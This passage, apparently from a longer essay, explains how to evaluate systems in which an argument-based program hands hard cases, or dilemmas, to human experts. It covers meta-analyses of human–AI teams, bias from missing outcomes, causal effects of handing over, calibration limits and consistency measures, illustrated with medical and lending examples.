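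Experts in the second condition also decide the 40 cases on which the program is confidently wrong. Their answers show how many of these errors a person would have caught, which data on dilemmas alone cannot show.

The main obstacle is sample size, since detecting a rise from 71% to 75% on dilemmas takes roughly 1,900 decisions with each display. Having several experts judge each dilemma reduces the number of dilemmas needed, but makes the result depend more heavily on the particular cases chosen.

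### What earlier experiments left out

Most experiments on people working with AI omit at least one of these conditions. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI working alone.

The project follows the same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. Both report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

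| People with AI, compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. A study that didn't test the AI alone would show only the improvement.

The 2024 average combines two opposite results, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports separately. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing showed gains, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

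These findings apply only loosely to dilemmas. The machine is weakest on a dilemma, so an expert with extra knowledge may well be more accurate, which is the favourable case. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, and handing over a dilemma also divides the work. But they call this analysis exploratory, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. They also excluded rule-based decision aids, so their data include no Gorgias programs. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers describe their own checks of 30 papers at each stage as a sanity check.

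The experiments may also have been too short for people to learn when to trust a machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition.

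The combination did worse than the better party when people saw explanations without feedback (g = −0.31) and somewhat better when they had both (g = 0.30), though the second estimate rests on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them could explain the difference. The difference is still a good reason for a trial to tell experts how their dilemmas turned out, when the outcome is known, and to report later cases separately from early ones. Experts who discover that the program's arguments from texture usually mislead them might do much better in their second month than in their first.

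### Why recorded answers are a poor substitute

Trials with experts are expensive, so researchers often simulate them. They take cases that people have already answered, apply the hand-over rule to each, and look up the recorded answer whenever the rule hands a case over.

A simulation that uses recorded answers can't test the effect of showing arguments, because the people who gave those answers never saw the arguments. Its score is the same whether the arguments are displayed clearly, confusingly or not at all. It can compare rules for choosing cases, but only if people's answers to a case don't depend on which other cases they receive.

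Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Too Much of the Same* that hand-over rules tend to pick out the rarer kind of case. In a set of chest X-rays, one of the two possible answers made up about 3% of the training data. When the rules were set to hand over a tenth of all X-rays, they handed over between 38% and 48% of the ones with the rare answer.

The researchers then asked 226 people to each classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. A hand-over rule had selected all the pictures. Some participants saw a balanced mixture of the two kinds, while others saw mostly one kind. Those with the unbalanced mixture were less accurate on whichever kind they saw most.

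The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a mixture and start to doubt correct answers when they don't get one, much as students become nervous when the answer to question after question is "C". A gynaecologist who works through a group of endometrial dilemmas in which nearly all the images are benign might likewise call a few malignant because she thinks some of them must be. Nobody could foresee this from her recorded answers on a normal mixture of patients. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) cites several other experiments in which contact with an AI system changed how people made decisions.

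### When nobody learns the right answer

All these measures require knowing which decisions were correct, but the decision itself often determines whether anyone finds out. For example, a patient may have a biopsy only if the growth looks malignant, so a malignant growth judged benign may go unnoticed.

Missing outcomes can make a harmful display look helpful. Imagine two groups of 100 dilemmas, each with 50 cancers, where only patients with a diagnosis of "malignant" have a biopsy:

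| | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Called malignant, so biopsied | 60 | 40 |
| Cancer confirmed | 45 | 34 |
| Accuracy among biopsied patients | 75% | 85% |
| Called benign, so not biopsied | 40 | 60 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 16 |
| Accuracy among all 100 patients | 80% | 78% |

The arguments made doctors reluctant to diagnose cancer and more than tripled the number of missed cases. The hospital's records don't show this because they lack the last two rows. Going by the other rows, the arguments appear to have raised accuracy by ten points.

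A hospital that can't fill in the missing rows can still work out how far off its accuracy figure might be. Without arguments, the records contain 45 correct diagnoses among 60 patients. The other 40 diagnoses could all be wrong or all be right, so accuracy lies somewhere between 45% and 85%. Following up a random sample of the 40 narrows the range. If the hospital checks ten of them and eight are benign, the best estimate for the whole group is 77%. The follow-up could be a later scan or a phone call after a year. The sample has to be random because patients who return by themselves are more likely to have symptoms.

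Missing outcomes also leave gaps in a program's running record of how well the expert is doing. Mou and colleagues therefore tested their system with feedback that arrived late, was wrong or never came.

### Estimating the effect of handing over

Usually either the expert or the machine decides a case, but not both, so even complete records of outcomes don't show what would have happened if the other had decided. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) treat handing over a case as medical researchers treat giving a drug, and ask what difference it made to the cases handed over.

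The answer is easy if the machine's own answers to the handed-over cases are available. The effect is the expert's accuracy on those cases minus the machine's accuracy on the same cases. Palomba and colleagues show how this relates to the more common measure, which is the whole system's gain over the machine alone:

gain in system accuracy = share of cases handed over × effect on those cases

If an expert got four of the five endometrial dilemmas right and the program's best guesses got three, the expert would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points on the dilemmas and by 2.2 points across the whole system. Both figures are correct, but only the first measures how much the expert helps on the cases they are given.

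When a program can't resolve a dilemma, it has no official answer, but its developers can have it store a best guess, such as the more common outcome in past cases with the same arguments. It should store the guess before the expert decides and keep it hidden from the expert. This takes almost no effort and automatically meets the first of the four conditions.

The average effect can be positive even if only some patients benefit. Palomba and colleagues studied a system that handed over a fifth of its chest X-ray cases, and estimated a gain of 21 points on those cases. The gain was 26 points for men, but it was smaller for women and could have been due to chance.

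When the machine's answers are missing, for example because its owner won't disclose them to an auditor, Palomba and colleagues compare cases on either side of the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a system gives each case a score and hands over those with a score of 0.60 or more. Cases at 0.59 and 0.61 should be much alike, except that the machine decides the first and the expert decides the second. If 70% of decisions are correct just below the cut-off and 78% just above it, handing cases over raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points for cases near the cut-off.

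The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off, and it provides no evidence about cases far from it. It also needs many cases close to the cut-off, and most of the estimates on real data were too imprecise to show an effect. More fundamentally, there may be no score by which a case could fall just short of being a dilemma, because a case either is one or is not.

Both methods require knowing the true outcome. They also don't show what the arguments contribute, because they compare the expert with the machine instead of one display with another. Palomba and colleagues leave for later work the question of how handing over changes people's behaviour, the problem Pesenti and colleagues found. A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure both what the arguments contribute and how behaviour changes.

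### A good expert can look bad on average

The arrangement can give disappointing results even when the expert has something to contribute. To choose correctly between a person and a model, a hand-over rule has to identify the cases where the person is better. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is generally impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe, because the rule can only use the person's accuracy averaged over that information.

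Suppose a program's best guess on a certain clash of arguments is right 70% of the time, whatever the patient's history. The gynaecologist is right 90% of the time for the half of these patients whose history settles the question, and 40% of the time for the other half. Her average is 65%, so a rule that compares averages will leave every case to the program, and the team will be right 70% of the time. If the rule could distinguish the two kinds of patient, it would send her only the first kind, and the team would be right 80% of the time.

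More data on the program's existing measurements would not recover those ten points. Researchers running a trial can reveal them by asking the expert to note each case where she used a fact that was not on the screen, and reporting her accuracy on those cases separately. If she is much more accurate in those cases, the program could request that fact before deciding who should answer.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that combining the two opinions suits such situations better than choosing between them. One existing method multiplies the model's probability for each possible diagnosis by how often the expert gives her current opinion when that diagnosis is correct. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of cancer, and the gynaecologist says "malignant" for 80% of cancers and 20% of benign growths. If she says "malignant", the weights are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for cancer and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for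 a benign growth, so the combined chance of cancer is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

The calculation that combines the expert's answer with the program's probabilities is correct only if the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the program's. If both rely on the same image, it counts some evidence twice. In one test with people's classifications of everyday images, the model with the most accurate probabilities never gave the best result when combined with those classifications. A trial could include this kind of calculation as a fifth condition with little extra work, since it needs only the expert's answers and the program's stored probabilities.

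The results of any trial also go out of date. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and others in which improving the AI made the team less accurate. An argument-based program that learns from its expert's rulings will change which cases it hands over, and she may do worse on the dilemmas that remain. A clinic should therefore repeat at least a small version of the trial after each substantial change.

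### When no answer is correct

Accuracy cannot be measured for the household that "may not" buy when funds are low. A program that represents this policy properly could also score lower on the learning assessment than one that does not. If the household bought in 60% of such cases, a program that always answers "buy" would match 60% of the records, while one that reports a dilemma would get half credit. Four other measures are available, but each can mislead if used alone.

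**Consistency.** A clinic or lender can slip the same dilemma into the queue twice, some weeks apart, or give it to two people. Raw agreement exaggerates consistency when one choice is common. If two loan officers each grant 80% of such loans regardless of the details, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

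If the officers agree on 76% of cases and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is 0.08 / 0.32, or 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Someone who always picks the first option on the screen will give the same answer both times a case is shown, so the second showing should reverse the order of the options. Consistency matters more for a lender, whose applicants can fairly expect the same answer if they are in the same position, than for a household, which may buy the bag one month and not the next without doing anything wrong.

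The expert who decides a case can write a sentence explaining why one argument prevailed. A reviewer can then check whether the sentence is true of the case and whether it addresses the losing argument. "Savings would cover six months of repayments" addresses the worry about an irregular income, but "good repayment record" merely repeats one of the arguments on the screen. Prentzas and colleagues expect experts to judge the program's explanations as well as its results, and reviewers can judge the expert in the same way. Reviewers should look for the deciding fact and ignore the style, because otherwise people who write well will score better than people who decide well but write badly.

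Decision time should include the wait before someone looks at the case, which may matter more to a loan applicant than the few minutes spent reading it. Faster decisions are an improvement only if the reasons given for them are as good as before, since decisions may be faster because people have stopped reading the cases.

A panel can judge a sample of past decisions without knowing who made them or which display the decision-makers used. The panel should see only what was known at the time, since a loan that later went unpaid will otherwise look like a foolish one. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses a similar measure, in which an organisation's experts judge an AI's output by the standards they apply to their own work. Their judgments help determine which answers the system may release and which it must pass to a person.

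For a personal choice, the best reviewer is the person who has to live with the result. After a month, the household could say whether it would make the same decision again given what it knew at the time, and whether the program had left out an important reason.
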